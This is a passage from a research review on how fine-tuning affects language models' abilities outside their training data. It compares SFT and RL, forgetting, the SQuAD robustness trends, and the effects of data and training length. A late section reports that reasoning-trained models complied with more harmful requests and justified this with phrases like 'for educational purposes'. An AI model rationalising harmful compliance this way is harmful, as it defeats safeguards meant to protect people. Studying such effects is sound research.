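Wang and colleagues call this format specialisation and tested how early it happens. They shuffled the RTE labels so that the answers were still "True" or "False" but had nothing to do with the sentences. A model can learn only the format from this data. At the start of training, the shuffled and the real data pushed the weights in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1. After 400 steps, the similarity was around 0.2. The model therefore learns the format first and the task later, which makes sense because every training example has the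 same format.

Their remedy is to store the task's format in a soft prompt, a short series of learned vectors placed before the input, instead of in the model. They first freeze the model and train the prompt, then freeze the prompt and train the model with the prompt still attached. Users then remove the prompt for any task with a different format. Trained this way on RTE, the model scored 92.8 on RTE, slightly above the 92.1 from standard fine-tuning, and 17.6 on TriviaQA, the same as the base model. When they trained the prompt and the model together, the TriviaQA score fell to 0.75, so the order of training matters.

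This success is also the main reply to the narrowing view. If a model can learn RTE without losing its ability to answer trivia questions, then learning RTE doesn't require the loss seen under standard fine-tuning. The one task with a large gain under standard fine-tuning was CB, where accuracy rose from 46.4 to 73.2. Like RTE, CB tests whether one statement follows from another. A researcher who tested only on CB would conclude that fine-tuning generalises well. In the rewording experiment, Yang and colleagues got a classification-tuned model to write summaries again, which also suggests that the model kept some of the ability it seemed to have lost.

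Two-stage training doesn't prevent every loss. After two-stage training on English-to-French translation, mT5 improved at translating into German and Romanian, but its TriviaQA score still fell from 17.6 to 13.6. mT5 is also a dated example, since its base scores were low and it had no general instruction training. Wang and colleagues left out FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned relative, because its developers had already trained it on the test datasets. A model that has learned to follow many formats might retain them better. Training on several tasks at once does seem to help. A mix of just RTE and French translation raised the average over the eight test tasks above the base model's, although summarisation and translation into German still got worse.

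### Forgetting under supervised fine-tuning

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of a model's earlier abilities during new training. Much of the recent work on it compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL).

Chu, Zhai and colleagues made the best-known comparison in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that takes text and images, on two tasks and then changed the rules. In the card puzzle from the last section, the model combines four cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king are all worth 10 in training and take their new values in the OOD test. In the other task, the model navigates city streets, using compass directions in training and directions such as "left" and "slightly right" in the OOD test. The prompt always states the current rule. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved or navigation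 steps taken correctly in the OOD tests.

| | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text only | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, with images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text only | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

RL raised every score, while SFT lowered them all. The same happened when the pictures changed instead of the rules. For models trained on black cards and tested on red ones, the score rose from 23.6 to 41.2 with RL and fell to 13.7 with SFT.

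The score most likely fell from 80.8 to 1.3 because the model kept giving compass directions whatever the prompt asked for, which is another example of format specialisation. A loss of spatial reasoning probably doesn't explain the fall, since choosing at random from a handful of directions would score much higher than 1.3.

The contrast between SFT and RL is also less clear-cut than the title suggests. RL started from a model that had already had some SFT. Without it, Llama gave rambling answers that RL could not usefully reward, and every attempt failed. In the image version of the card puzzle, SFT did worse than RL even under the training rule, so that result is weak evidence about generalisation. The RL set-up also let the model try again after a program had checked its answer. On the text version of the puzzle, RL improved the OOD score by 5.99 points with ten checks but by only 0.48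 with one. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the SFT data lacked long worked reasoning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to narrow the gap between SFT and RL by filtering the training data.

#### Distance from the base model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer an explanation of why SFT and RL differ. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. They varied the training settings across dozens of versions so that they could compare SFT and RL models that had learned the new task equally well. The RL models scored nearly as well as before on the six benchmarks, while the SFT models' scores fell further as they improved at the new task, most of all when that task was mathematics.

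What predicted the loss was how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y | x) · ln[π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

where π₀(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives to answer y on input x, and π(y | x) is the fine-tuned model's. The sum runs over all possible answers, and the experimenters average it over inputs from the new task.

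Suppose a question has two equally good answers, "one half" and "0.5". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 goes to wrong answers. These two invented fine-tuned models are both right 99% of the time:

| | "one half" | "0.5" | Wrong answers | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Model B | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2.74 |

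RL tends to produce something like model A. It trains on the model's own answers, so the ones the base model favoured remain the most likely. SFT moves the model towards the reference answers, and if those are all "0.5", the result is model B. In these experiments, the reference answers for maths and chemistry came from other models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested the idea on a tiny network that had already learned to recognise clothes, training it to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one, so the network could solve the task in many ways. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. The size of the change in the weights explained between 34% and 58%, depending on how they measured it. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation in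 forgetting.

In the digit experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct labels were closest to the base network's own predictions and used them for SFT. The resulting network forgot less than one trained with RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model did about as well as RL. In a separate comparison on the chemistry task, sampling the language model's answers and training on the correct ones gave results similar to full RL. SFT therefore seems to cause forgetting largely because of where its answers come from.

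A model could still score lower on a benchmark only because the format of its answers changed. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the base model's, on a scale where 1 means no change. RL models scored 0.94 and SFT models 0.56, so SFT had changed more than the format of the answers. It is less clear how much of that change is lost ability, because changes in internal activity explained only about half of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment.

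Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, found a similar contrast inside larger models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same data with SFT and with RL, then compared the models' internal features. SFT quickly added many specialised features, while RL largely preserved those of the base model. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, SFT lowered the score from 77.6 to 30.1, while RL lowered it to 76.1. SFT's drops on the four other general tests were much smaller, between 2 and 7.5 points.

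The link between distance and forgetting may also be looser than *RL's Razor* suggests. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) measured KL divergence and forgetting across several language models and datasets and found a correlation of 0.52, which explains about 27% of the variation. The figure in the earlier experiments was 71%, but it came from a curved fit, which can explain more. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why distance on the new task should damage old abilities, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models, though they found that SFT produced much the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

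Even so, *Retaining by Doing* and *RL's Razor* both find that SFT on answers generated during RL causes less forgetting than ordinary SFT. This finding is the best reply to the claim that fine-tuning inevitably makes a model forget. The method is easiest to use when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics. Someone fine-tuning on summaries written by journalists has no such program, and the journalists' wording may be very different from anything the base model would have written.

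## The view that scores on new datasets follow scores on the training dataset

Other researchers see less of a trade-off. They think a model that improves on the dataset it was trained on usually improves on similar datasets too, that its in-distribution (ID) score predicts by how much, and that the training method makes little difference. Fine-tuned models still score lower on out-of-distribution (OOD) data than on their own test sets, but in this view, developers who want a higher OOD score should mostly work on raising the ID score.

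The main evidence comes from question answering, because it has many datasets that share a format but differ in the sources of their text and questions.

### The test sets

Paid online workers wrote SQuAD's questions while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph, and every answer is a stretch of text from that paragraph. A model can therefore answer a question by finding the right stretch, even if it didn't already know the answer.

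The 2019 MRQA (Machine Reading for Question Answering) competition used this format to test generalisation. The organisers converted 18 existing datasets to it (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019, *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*). Teams trained their systems on six, including SQuAD, and the organisers scored the systems on the other twelve, six of which they kept secret. The winning system averaged 72.5 F1 on the twelve, 10.7 points more than the organisers' own BERT model.

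The table shows SQuAD and the eleven other MRQA datasets that appear in the largest study described below.

| Dataset | Source of the questions | Passages | Written from the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Online workers | Wikipedia | Yes |
| HotpotQA | Online workers, asked to combine two paragraphs | Wikipedia | Yes |
| DROP | Online workers, asked for questions about quantities | Wikipedia | Yes |
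| RACE | English exams for Chinese pupils | Exam texts | Yes |
| TextbookQA | Middle-school science lessons | Textbooks | Yes |
| NewsQA | Online workers who saw only a headline and summary | CNN articles | No |
| DuoRC | Online workers who saw a different summary of the film | Film plots | No |
| Natural Questions | Google searches | Wikipedia | No |
| TriviaQA | Quiz websites | Web pages | No |
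| SearchQA | The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Web snippets | No |
| BioASQ | Biomedical experts | Research abstracts | No |
| RelationExtraction | Templates filled in from a store of facts | Wikipedia sentences | No |

The last column matters because it affects how closely a question's wording matches the answer's. Someone who has just read a passage asks about what it contains, while someone typing a search query doesn't know what the page will say, so their wording is less likely to match.

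In the conversion, the organisers also removed the answer options from RACE and TextbookQA, which were multiple-choice tests. Fisch and colleagues warn that this can leave a passage with several correct answers, in which case a model could lose marks for a correct answer.

A drop in score from SQuAD to one of these datasets can therefore have several causes. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, point out that even people's F1 scores differ by 10 points between SQuAD and NewsQA. They wanted to change one thing at a time, so they repeated SQuAD's question-writing procedure on different text, with the same instructions and interface. They called the resulting four test sets SquadShifts. Each has roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions, and the sets cover new Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon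 reviews of home and kitchen products, respectively.

### A line through a hundred models

Miller and colleagues ran more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard on the new sets. They also answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 SQuAD questions. The last column gives the slope of a straight line fitted to the models' scores, which is the number of extra F1 points on the new set for each extra point on SQuAD.

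| New test set | Average drop, models | Average drop, people | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 |

The small drop on new Wikipedia articles shows that years of competition on the same test set had not made models overfit to its questions. The models did much worse on Reddit and Amazon text. People lost only about 3 points there, so the questions were still answerable. Differences in answer type, sentence structure and required reasoning explained little of the models' drop, and its cause remains unclear.

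The best evidence for the trend is how well the line fits. A model's SQuAD score explained 89% of the variation in Amazon scores and more on the other sets. The gap also shrank as models improved. An older model, AllenNLP's version of BiDAF, scored 77.2 on SQuAD and 56.2 on Amazon reviews, a gap of 21 points. XLNet-123, one of the best, scored 94.9 and 85.7, a gap of about 9. (This is partly a ceiling effect, because a model that already scores 90 on SQuAD can gain at most 10 points there and has much more room on Amazon.)

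Some models were far from the line. One version of XLNet lost nearly 10 points of F1 and 40 of exact match on the New York Times set, far more than models with similar SQuAD scores. Delphi, the best MRQA entry that Miller and colleagues tested, scored well above the line on Reddit and Amazon. Training on six datasets instead of one may have made Delphi more robust, but many of the other MRQA entries showed little or no benefit from varied training data.

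The bigger limitation is that all of the leaderboard models had already been trained for SQuAD. The line compares models that differ in design and pre-training as well as in SQuAD score, so further fine-tuning may not move a single model along it. In the last section's experiments on image classifiers, effective robustness rose and then fell within a single training run. A proper test of this view of fine-tuning requires models adapted in different ways, including some with no fine-tuning.

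### More than 350 models, adapted in different ways

Awadalla and colleagues included such models. They used SQuAD as the ID dataset, and the four SquadShifts sets and eleven MRQA datasets as the OOD datasets. Their models had between 11 million and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and came in three designs. Encoder-only models such as BERT process the whole text at once and are normally used to label it. Decoder-only models such as GPT-2 generate text one piece at a time. Encoder-decoder models such as T5 process the input text first and then generate new text.

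Architecture made little difference, as models of all three designs followed the same trend. For the basic comparison, the experimenters added a span-prediction head to each model, an output layer that marks where the answer starts and ends in the passage, and then fine-tuned all the weights on SQuAD. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the designs had different pre-training data, but a large advantage for any one of them would probably have shown up.

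Awadalla and colleagues found that model size made little difference to effective robustness. They compared models of different sizes within the BERT and GPT-2 families, so that design and pre-training data stayed the same. A larger model may well score higher on both SQuAD and the OOD sets, but its OOD score will be about what you would expect from its SQuAD score.

Models trained with parameter-efficient fine-tuning also followed the trend. Awadalla and colleagues tested LoRA, prefix-tuning and two kinds of adapter, and found no noticeable difference in robustness from full fine-tuning. The same was true of RXF and FreeLB, two training methods designed to improve robustness. Earlier claims for these methods were based on tests that compared only a few models and did not cover question answering widely.

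#### Models above the trend

Three groups did better on OOD data than their SQuAD scores predicted:

- models given a zero-shot prompt
- models using in-context learning
- models fine-tuned on a small number of SQuAD examples to write out the answer, with no new output layer

The new output layer seems to matter, because models fine-tuned on equally few examples with a span-prediction head stayed close to the main trend. This fits the feature-distortion theory in the last section, in which a randomly initialised layer causes much of the damage. It doesn't test that theory directly, though, because the two kinds of fine-tuning also train the model to produce different kinds of output.

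GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B were even further above the trend than the other models in the small-sample group. They were the only models in that group with more than a billion parameters, so their robustness could come from their size or their design. When the experimenters increased the number of SQuAD examples used to fine-tune GPT models from 16 to 1,024, ID scores rose and effective robustness fell.

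#### Individual datasets

Scores differ across the 15 sets in ways the averages don't show. All the models scored nearly as well on the new Wikipedia questions as on SQuAD, so including that set slightly raises the average OOD score.

SearchQA was a partial exception to the trend. Higher SQuAD scores brought smaller gains there than on other datasets. Among models using zero-shot prompting or in-context learning, only GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT, two large decoder-only models, kept their extra robustness there. On DROP, scores improved much faster once a fine-tuned model had passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD, so predictions based on weaker models would have been too low.

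Most points on the plots represent one training run each. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large repeatedly with different random seeds and found that robustness differed little on average, which makes the overall pattern more credible. However, they fine-tuned only on SQuAD, and another training dataset could give a different trend.

### Why both sides cite the same study

The study offers some evidence that fine-tuning narrows a model. Effective robustness was highest in the models with the least SQuAD training and fell as the number of training examples rose. Awadalla and colleagues compare this to earlier findings that fine-tuning can make a model too specialised.

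People who think that OOD scores follow ID scores can point to the main trend among hundreds of fine-tuned models, where higher SQuAD scores went with higher OOD scores almost regardless of how the model was built. They can also point to the earlier comparison, in which the best fine-tuned model matched the best in-context model on the OOD sets and led by more than 10 points on SQuAD.

That comparison can support either view, and both readings are correct, because they compare the result with different alternatives. On the narrowing view, the 10 extra points on SQuAD should have brought higher OOD scores, and they didn't. On the opposing view, the developer gained those points without lowering OOD scores.

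Neither side can read a before-after change from it, because the two best models need not have the same base model.

The results rule out the simplest version of this view, in which the adaptation method never matters, because in-context models do not fall on the same line as fine-tuned models. A weaker version holds for models fine-tuned on the full SQuAD training set, whose SQuAD scores are a good guide to their average scores on other extractive datasets.

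### Does freezing the model help?

An earlier result seemed to show that one parameter-efficient method transfers better than full fine-tuning. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) froze every weight in T5 and trained only a soft prompt, the short series of learned vectors described in the last section. A five-vector soft prompt for the 11-billion-parameter T5 has 20,480 trainable numbers. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, prompt tuning was worse than full fine-tuning for small models but matched it for the largest.

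Lester and colleagues trained on SQuAD and tested on MRQA's out-of-domain datasets. Prompt tuning did better than full fine-tuning on most of them, including TextbookQA, where it scored 12.5 F1 points higher. Full fine-tuning did better on some, including DROP. They argue that the prompt stores what is specific to the task and leaves the model's general knowledge of language unchanged, which should help when the subject changes.

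This seems to conflict with the 350-model study, where methods that freeze most of the weights did not improve robustness. But that study tested prefix-tuning, which adds learned vectors at every layer, rather than prompt tuning, which adds them only at the input. The results may also differ because of how each group weighs the datasets, since a single gain of 12.5 points raises an average over a few datasets much more than an average over 15. On balance, the larger study is better evidence about parameter-efficient methods in general, but the advantage for prompt tuning on textbook questions could still be real.

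### Comparing the same models

Some of in-context learning's reputation for generalising well may come from unequal comparisons. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) criticise earlier researchers for comparing fine-tuning and in-context learning on models of different sizes. If a large model with a few examples in its prompt beats a small fine-tuned one, either the method or the size could be responsible.

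Mosbach and colleagues compared fine-tuning with in-context learning, using the same models (125 million to 30 billion parameters) and the same number of examples for both. They found that fine-tuned models can generalise well to challenge datasets, which are test sets designed to be difficult. This weakens the claim that in-context learning is inherently better on unfamiliar data.

It is consistent with the finding that in-context models are above the SQuAD trend. Both methods used only a few examples in these experiments, and small-sample fine-tuning was also above the trend in the 350-model study when the model kept its original output layer. The two studies suggest that how much a model trains on the ID dataset may matter more than whether it trains on it at all.

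### Does needing fewer examples help?

If SQuAD training gradually reduces a model's robustness, a model that reaches a given SQuAD score with fewer examples should do better on new data, because it has had less opportunity to learn SQuAD's peculiarities. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, using 14 datasets for question answering, judging sentiment, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (inference).

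One model is more sample-efficient than another if it needs fewer training examples to reach the same ID score. Comparing OOD scores fairly requires models with equal ID scores, which are hard to produce on purpose. Liu and colleagues therefore trained each model on ID subsets of many sizes and interpolated between the results. This let them estimate how many examples a model would need to reach any given ID score, and its OOD score at that point.

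They tried three ways to improve sample efficiency, and the effect on average robustness depended on the task.

| Change | Question answering | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger BERT model | No real change | Improved | No real change |
| More pre-training data for RoBERTa | No real change | Improved | Improved |
| Fine-tuning with a natural-language prompt | Not tested | Improved with few examples | Improved with few examples |

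Prompt-based fine-tuning lost its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning at about 130 training examples for sentiment analysis and 1,000 for natural language inference. Beyond that, the two methods were equally efficient and robust. Zero-shot prompting uses no in-distribution examples, yet it was no more robust than prompt-based fine-tuning in these experiments. This counts against the idea that every training example reduces robustness.

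The question-answering results support the view that OOD scores follow ID scores. Larger models and models with more pre-training needed fewer SQuAD examples, yet on average their OOD scores were what their SQuAD scores would predict. (More pre-training did improve robustness on the biomedical questions of BioASQ, so the average again hides a difference between datasets.)

The sentiment results include a clear counterexample. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models on SST-2, where each film review is a single sentence, and tested them on IMDb, where reviews are paragraphs. Larger models scored higher on SST-2 but no higher on IMDb. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the models had learned from short texts and that greater size did not help them with long ones. ID gains carry over only if the same improvement helps on the OOD data, and better reading of single sentences apparently did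 not help with the longer reviews.

### What newer models show

The leaderboard models date from 2020 or earlier, and the newest models in the 350-model study date from 2022. Most current models have had general instruction training before anyone fine-tunes them for a task, and their pre-training data probably includes SQuAD or text about it. Researchers have also recently tested other kinds of question, including exam questions that a model must answer from memory.

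#### Medical questions in Italian

In February 2026, Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, fine-tuned small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on Italian medical tasks. The training data included exam questions and named entity recognition, which means picking out mentions of things such as diseases and drugs in a text. The experimenters held back six datasets for OOD testing, three for each of these two tasks. They reported average OOD gains of 11.9 points for Llama, 6.1 for Qwen and 3.9 for Gemma, which had also had extra pre-training on medical text. (Gemma's scores on the individual datasets imply a gain of nearer 7.)

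Those gains come entirely from entity recognition. This table averages the scores on the three OOD datasets for each task.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity recognition, before | 18.3 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Entity recognition, after | 42.3 | 39.7 | 44.6 |
| Exam questions, before | 29.6 | 29.5 | 41.9 |
| Exam questions, after | 29.5 | 29.1 | 34.0 |

The flat results for Llama and Gemma count against the view that gains on the training dataset carry over to new datasets. On the exam dataset used in training, Llama rose from 35.6 to 59.2 and Gemma from 37.2 to 61.8. These gains of about 24 points are well above the margin of error, which is about 9 points for a test with 125 questions. The same training did not raise either model's scores on exams from other sources. If those exams have four options per question, guessing would score 25%, so the two models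 had little relevant knowledge before or after training.

Qwen's drop in score is harder to interpret because the model was tested differently before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it had four worked examples and constrained decoding, which blocks any output that would break the required format. Afterwards, it had only an instruction. On the Italian admission test, fine-tuned Qwen scored 39.4. The untuned model scored 0.2 with only an instruction, 39.0 with four examples, and 51.8 with four examples and constrained decoding. Depending on the baseline, fine-tuning raised the score by 39 points, barely changed it, or lowered it by 12. On the other two exams, fine-tuned Qwen also scored about the same as the untuned model with four examples alone. Some of the apparent drop may come from badly formatted answers, and testing the fine-tuned model with constrained decoding would show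 how much.

The difference between the two tasks may help explain why SQuAD gave such an optimistic picture. In SQuAD and the MRQA datasets, the answer is in the passage, and in entity recognition the disease or drug is in the clinical note. A model can learn to find and copy the right words in one collection of texts and use the same skill on another. A medical exam mostly tests facts, and the 434 exam questions in the training set can't have covered many of the facts in the other exams.

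Even for entity recognition, the gain depended on how similar the new data were to the training data. All three models improved least on psychiatric records, where they had to find cognitive symptoms, a type of entity absent from the training data. Ferrazzi and colleagues scored an entity as correct only if it matched exactly, so some of the larger gains on other datasets may come from learning where an entity should begin and end.

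#### Survey questions and general knowledge

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (October 2026), Jo fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to predict how people's answers to a question are distributed. The study found both a gain and a loss on the same out-of-distribution (OOD) test. One dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls. If 54% of respondents chose option A on a question about education spending, the model should give that option a probability of 0.54. The other dataset comes from the game show *Family Feud*, where contestants guess popular short answers to questions such as "Besides books, name something people read."

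Both kinds of training brought the model closer to people's answers on unseen questions from the dataset it was trained on. Jo then tested it on MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including mathematics, law and medicine. After training on OpinionQA, the model answered a smaller share of questions correctly in almost all of the 15 subjects that Jo charted, but after training on *Family Feud* it answered a larger share correctly in all of them.

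An ID gain therefore didn't predict even whether the OOD score would rise or fall. Jo suggests that OpinionQA interfered with MMLU because both use lettered options, whereas *Family Feud* trained the model to give short written answers and contains more general knowledge. This is plausible but untested. OpinionQA made the model less certain on MMLU, but spreading probability more evenly over the letters would not by itself change which letter is most probable, so the training must also have changed how the model ranked the options.

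The results were more consistent when the task stayed the same. Jo fine-tuned separate models on polls about eight topics, such as religion, politics and COVID, and tested each on the other topics. Scores improved for nearly every combination, with some of the largest gains between related topics, such as politics and trust in institutions. This agrees with the SQuAD results, where only the source changed.

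The MMLU result comes from one small model, and some subjects have only about 100 questions, so the change in any single subject could be chance. The consistency across subjects is more convincing than the size of any one change. The result also covers only multiple-choice questions, which don't test how well a model generates text. When Jo asked the *Family Feud* model for a joke, it usually stopped before the punchline.

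## The view that the outcome depends on data, training length and model

Other researchers think that fine-tuning can raise or lower the out-of-distribution (OOD) score, depending on what is in the training data, how long the training lasts and how capable the base model is. They would consider it normal that one small model in the last section got worse at general-knowledge questions after training on opinion polls, and better after training on game-show answers. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one of these three conditions at a time.

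### Training length

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned base models, which had no instruction training, on 20,480 mathematical problems. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, generated the solutions. Each solution contains long reasoning, including false starts and checks, followed by a step-by-step summary and an answer. A program discarded every solution with a wrong final answer.

The researchers first trained Qwen3-14B-Base for one epoch (a single pass through the data), as in some earlier studies. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 77.8% to 90.5%. Its science score rose by less than 3 points, and its score for following instructions fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. Anyone who stopped training there would have concluded that fine-tuning had narrowed the model's abilities.

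The next table shows the results when they planned for eight epochs instead, averaged over three training runs. An update is one adjustment of the weights, made here after every 256 examples, and a token is a word or part of a word.

| | Before training | 20 updates | 80 updates (1 epoch) | 640 updates (8 epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | 77.8% | 68.2% | 90.6% | 95.3% |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 54.5% |
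| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 41.8% | 29.3% | 46.1% | 63.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 68.4% |
| Tokens per science answer | 1,000 | 23,300 | 17,000 | 9,000 |

All four scores dipped and then rose above the base model's. Answer length, shown in the last row, may explain the dip. The experimenters cut answers off at 32,768 tokens, and the average answer was 23,300 tokens long, so many answers probably hit the limit before reaching a conclusion. In one example from early in training, the model worked on a geometry problem until it reached the limit. The model seems to have learned to write at length before it learned to reason its way to an answer, so the dip probably doesn't mean it had lost its knowledge of science.

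Answer length could therefore be a useful warning sign, because a developer can measure it without labelled OOD data. If answers are still getting shorter, it may be too early to judge the model.

Not every score recovers. Granite-4.1-8B, a base model from IBM, fell from 31.6% to 9.6% on the science questions and then rose to 50.2%. But its score for following instructions was 55.2% before training and still only 42.3% after eight epochs.

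Repetition mattered more than variety. With the same number of updates, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave a science score of 59.9%, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. But after 16 epochs at a constant high learning rate (the size of each update), both OOD and maths scores fell broadly.

#### When longer training makes things worse

In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that out-of-distribution (OOD) scores rose early and fell later. They trained more than 100 models, each combining a language model with a model that processes DNA, RNA or protein data. In the DNA task, the model identifies how a genetic variant leads to a disease through a network of molecular interactions. The OOD questions use networks that were not in the training data.

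With Qwen3-1.7B as the language model, in-distribution (ID) accuracy on the DNA task rose from about 68% after one epoch of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to about 90% after 16. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy peaked at about 73% after two to four epochs and fell to about 68% by epoch 32. Versions built on Qwen3-4B also peaked early and then declined on DNA, RNA and protein tasks.

It isn't clear why the maths and biology results differ. The DNA and RNA training sets had only about 1,000 examples each, so the models may have memorised them sooner. The language models used for biology were also much smaller than Qwen3-14B, and the biology tests involved unfamiliar mechanisms as well as unfamiliar questions. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

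Fesser and colleagues recommend adding data rather than epochs. In a single pass through the protein data, increasing the number of examples from 4,000 to 20,000 doubled the smaller model's OOD score, from 0.11 to 0.22 on a scale of 0 to 1. But the larger dataset also meant five times as many updates, so some of the gain may come from longer training. The maths comparison is better evidence because it kept the number of updates the same.

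Reinforcement learning (RL) helped when it followed SFT. Starting from the SFT checkpoints that did best on validation data, RL raised OOD accuracy on the DNA task by about 5 points. On the protein task, the larger model gained about 0.08 between its first RL checkpoint and its best. That figure probably slightly overstates the gain, since it uses the best checkpoint from a single training run. Both gains are measured from an earlier stage of fine-tuning. There is no useful base score, because the layers connecting each language model to the biological model it is paired with need training before the combination can work.

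### Training data

Ren and colleagues also kept the training schedule fixed and changed the data. This table shows Qwen3-14B-Base after eight epochs on each dataset. (They give the base model's science score as 44.1% here and 41.8% elsewhere.)

| Training data | Maths | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Solutions with long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
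| The same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown puzzles with long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

NuminaMath is a public collection of human-written solutions, many of them short and some with steps missing. The NuminaMath row uses the same problems as the two rows above it. Training on these solutions lowered every score in the table. The science drop could be chance, since GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, but the coding score fell by 17 points on a test of 511 problems. Several earlier studies of SFT used NuminaMath, so their poor OOD results may be due more to the data than to SFT.

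NuminaMath differs from the long-reasoning data in both the quality of its solutions and the presence of reasoning. The middle row separates these two effects. On the science questions, better solutions added about 10 points and reasoning added another 15.

The first difference may not be purely one of quality, because a relative of the base model wrote the better solutions and people wrote the others. Shenfeld and colleagues found that models forget less when the training answers resemble what the base model would have written, which could account for some of the 10 points. However, long reasoning doesn't have to come from a relative. Qwen3-8B-Base did better on science after training on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, another developer's model, than after training on reasoning from Qwen3-32B (55.0% against 48.5%).

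Countdown is a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training on it raised the science score by 9 points, although the game teaches no science and almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic. Its solutions involve trying something, noticing that it fails and going back. Ren and colleagues think the model learned this procedure and used it elsewhere. This is plausible, but training on long answers may also have led the model to reason for longer on each question.

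### Model strength

The same long-reasoning data had very different effects on Qwen3 base models of different sizes.

| Parameters | Coding, before | Coding, after | Science, before | Science, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 9.1% | 7.0% | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| 4 billion | 20.6% | 24.4% | 14.6% | 37.9% |
| 8 billion | 29.1% | 31.0% | 37.5% | 48.5% |
| 14 billion | 37.5% | 55.1% | 41.8% | 63.3% |

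On coding, only the largest model gained much. The science scores are harder to interpret because guessing among the four options would score 25%, and the two smallest base models scored well below that. They must often have failed to give an answer that the program could read. Some of the 4-billion-parameter model's 23-point gain therefore probably came just from learning to answer in the required form.

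After training, the smallest model's science answers averaged 28,200 tokens, so most probably reached the token limit. When it trained on the solutions without the reasoning, it scored 27.1%, about the same as guessing. It did improve on one reasoning test, going from 22.0% to 33.7% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Overall, weaker models gained little in these results, but that may not hold with shorter training answers or a higher limit.

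Model size is also only a rough guide to ability. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than Qwen3-14B but started with a much lower maths score, which training on Countdown barely changed (from 53.7% to 54.5%).

### Better reasoning and worse safety

Harmful requests are OOD for a model fine-tuned on mathematics, and training on long reasoning made the model comply with more of them. Ren and colleagues gave the models 300 such requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. Qwen3-14B-Base fully complied with 20.0% of them before training on maths solutions with long reasoning and 53.7% after. Training on the same solutions without the reasoning raised the figure only to 23.3%, so the maths itself can't be the main cause of the increase.

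After long-reasoning training, the model often wrote a justification such as "for educational purposes" in its reasoning and then gave the harmful answer. Such phrases appeared in 67.3% of its responses, up from 6.3%. Across checkpoints, their frequency and the model's compliance with harmful requests rose almost exactly together. This doesn't prove that the phrases caused the compliance, because both could result from a general habit of working around obstacles. One training run can greatly improve some OOD scores and seriously worsen another, and a developer who looked only at an average over reasoning tests would miss the harm.

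### Giving SFT the same advantages as RL

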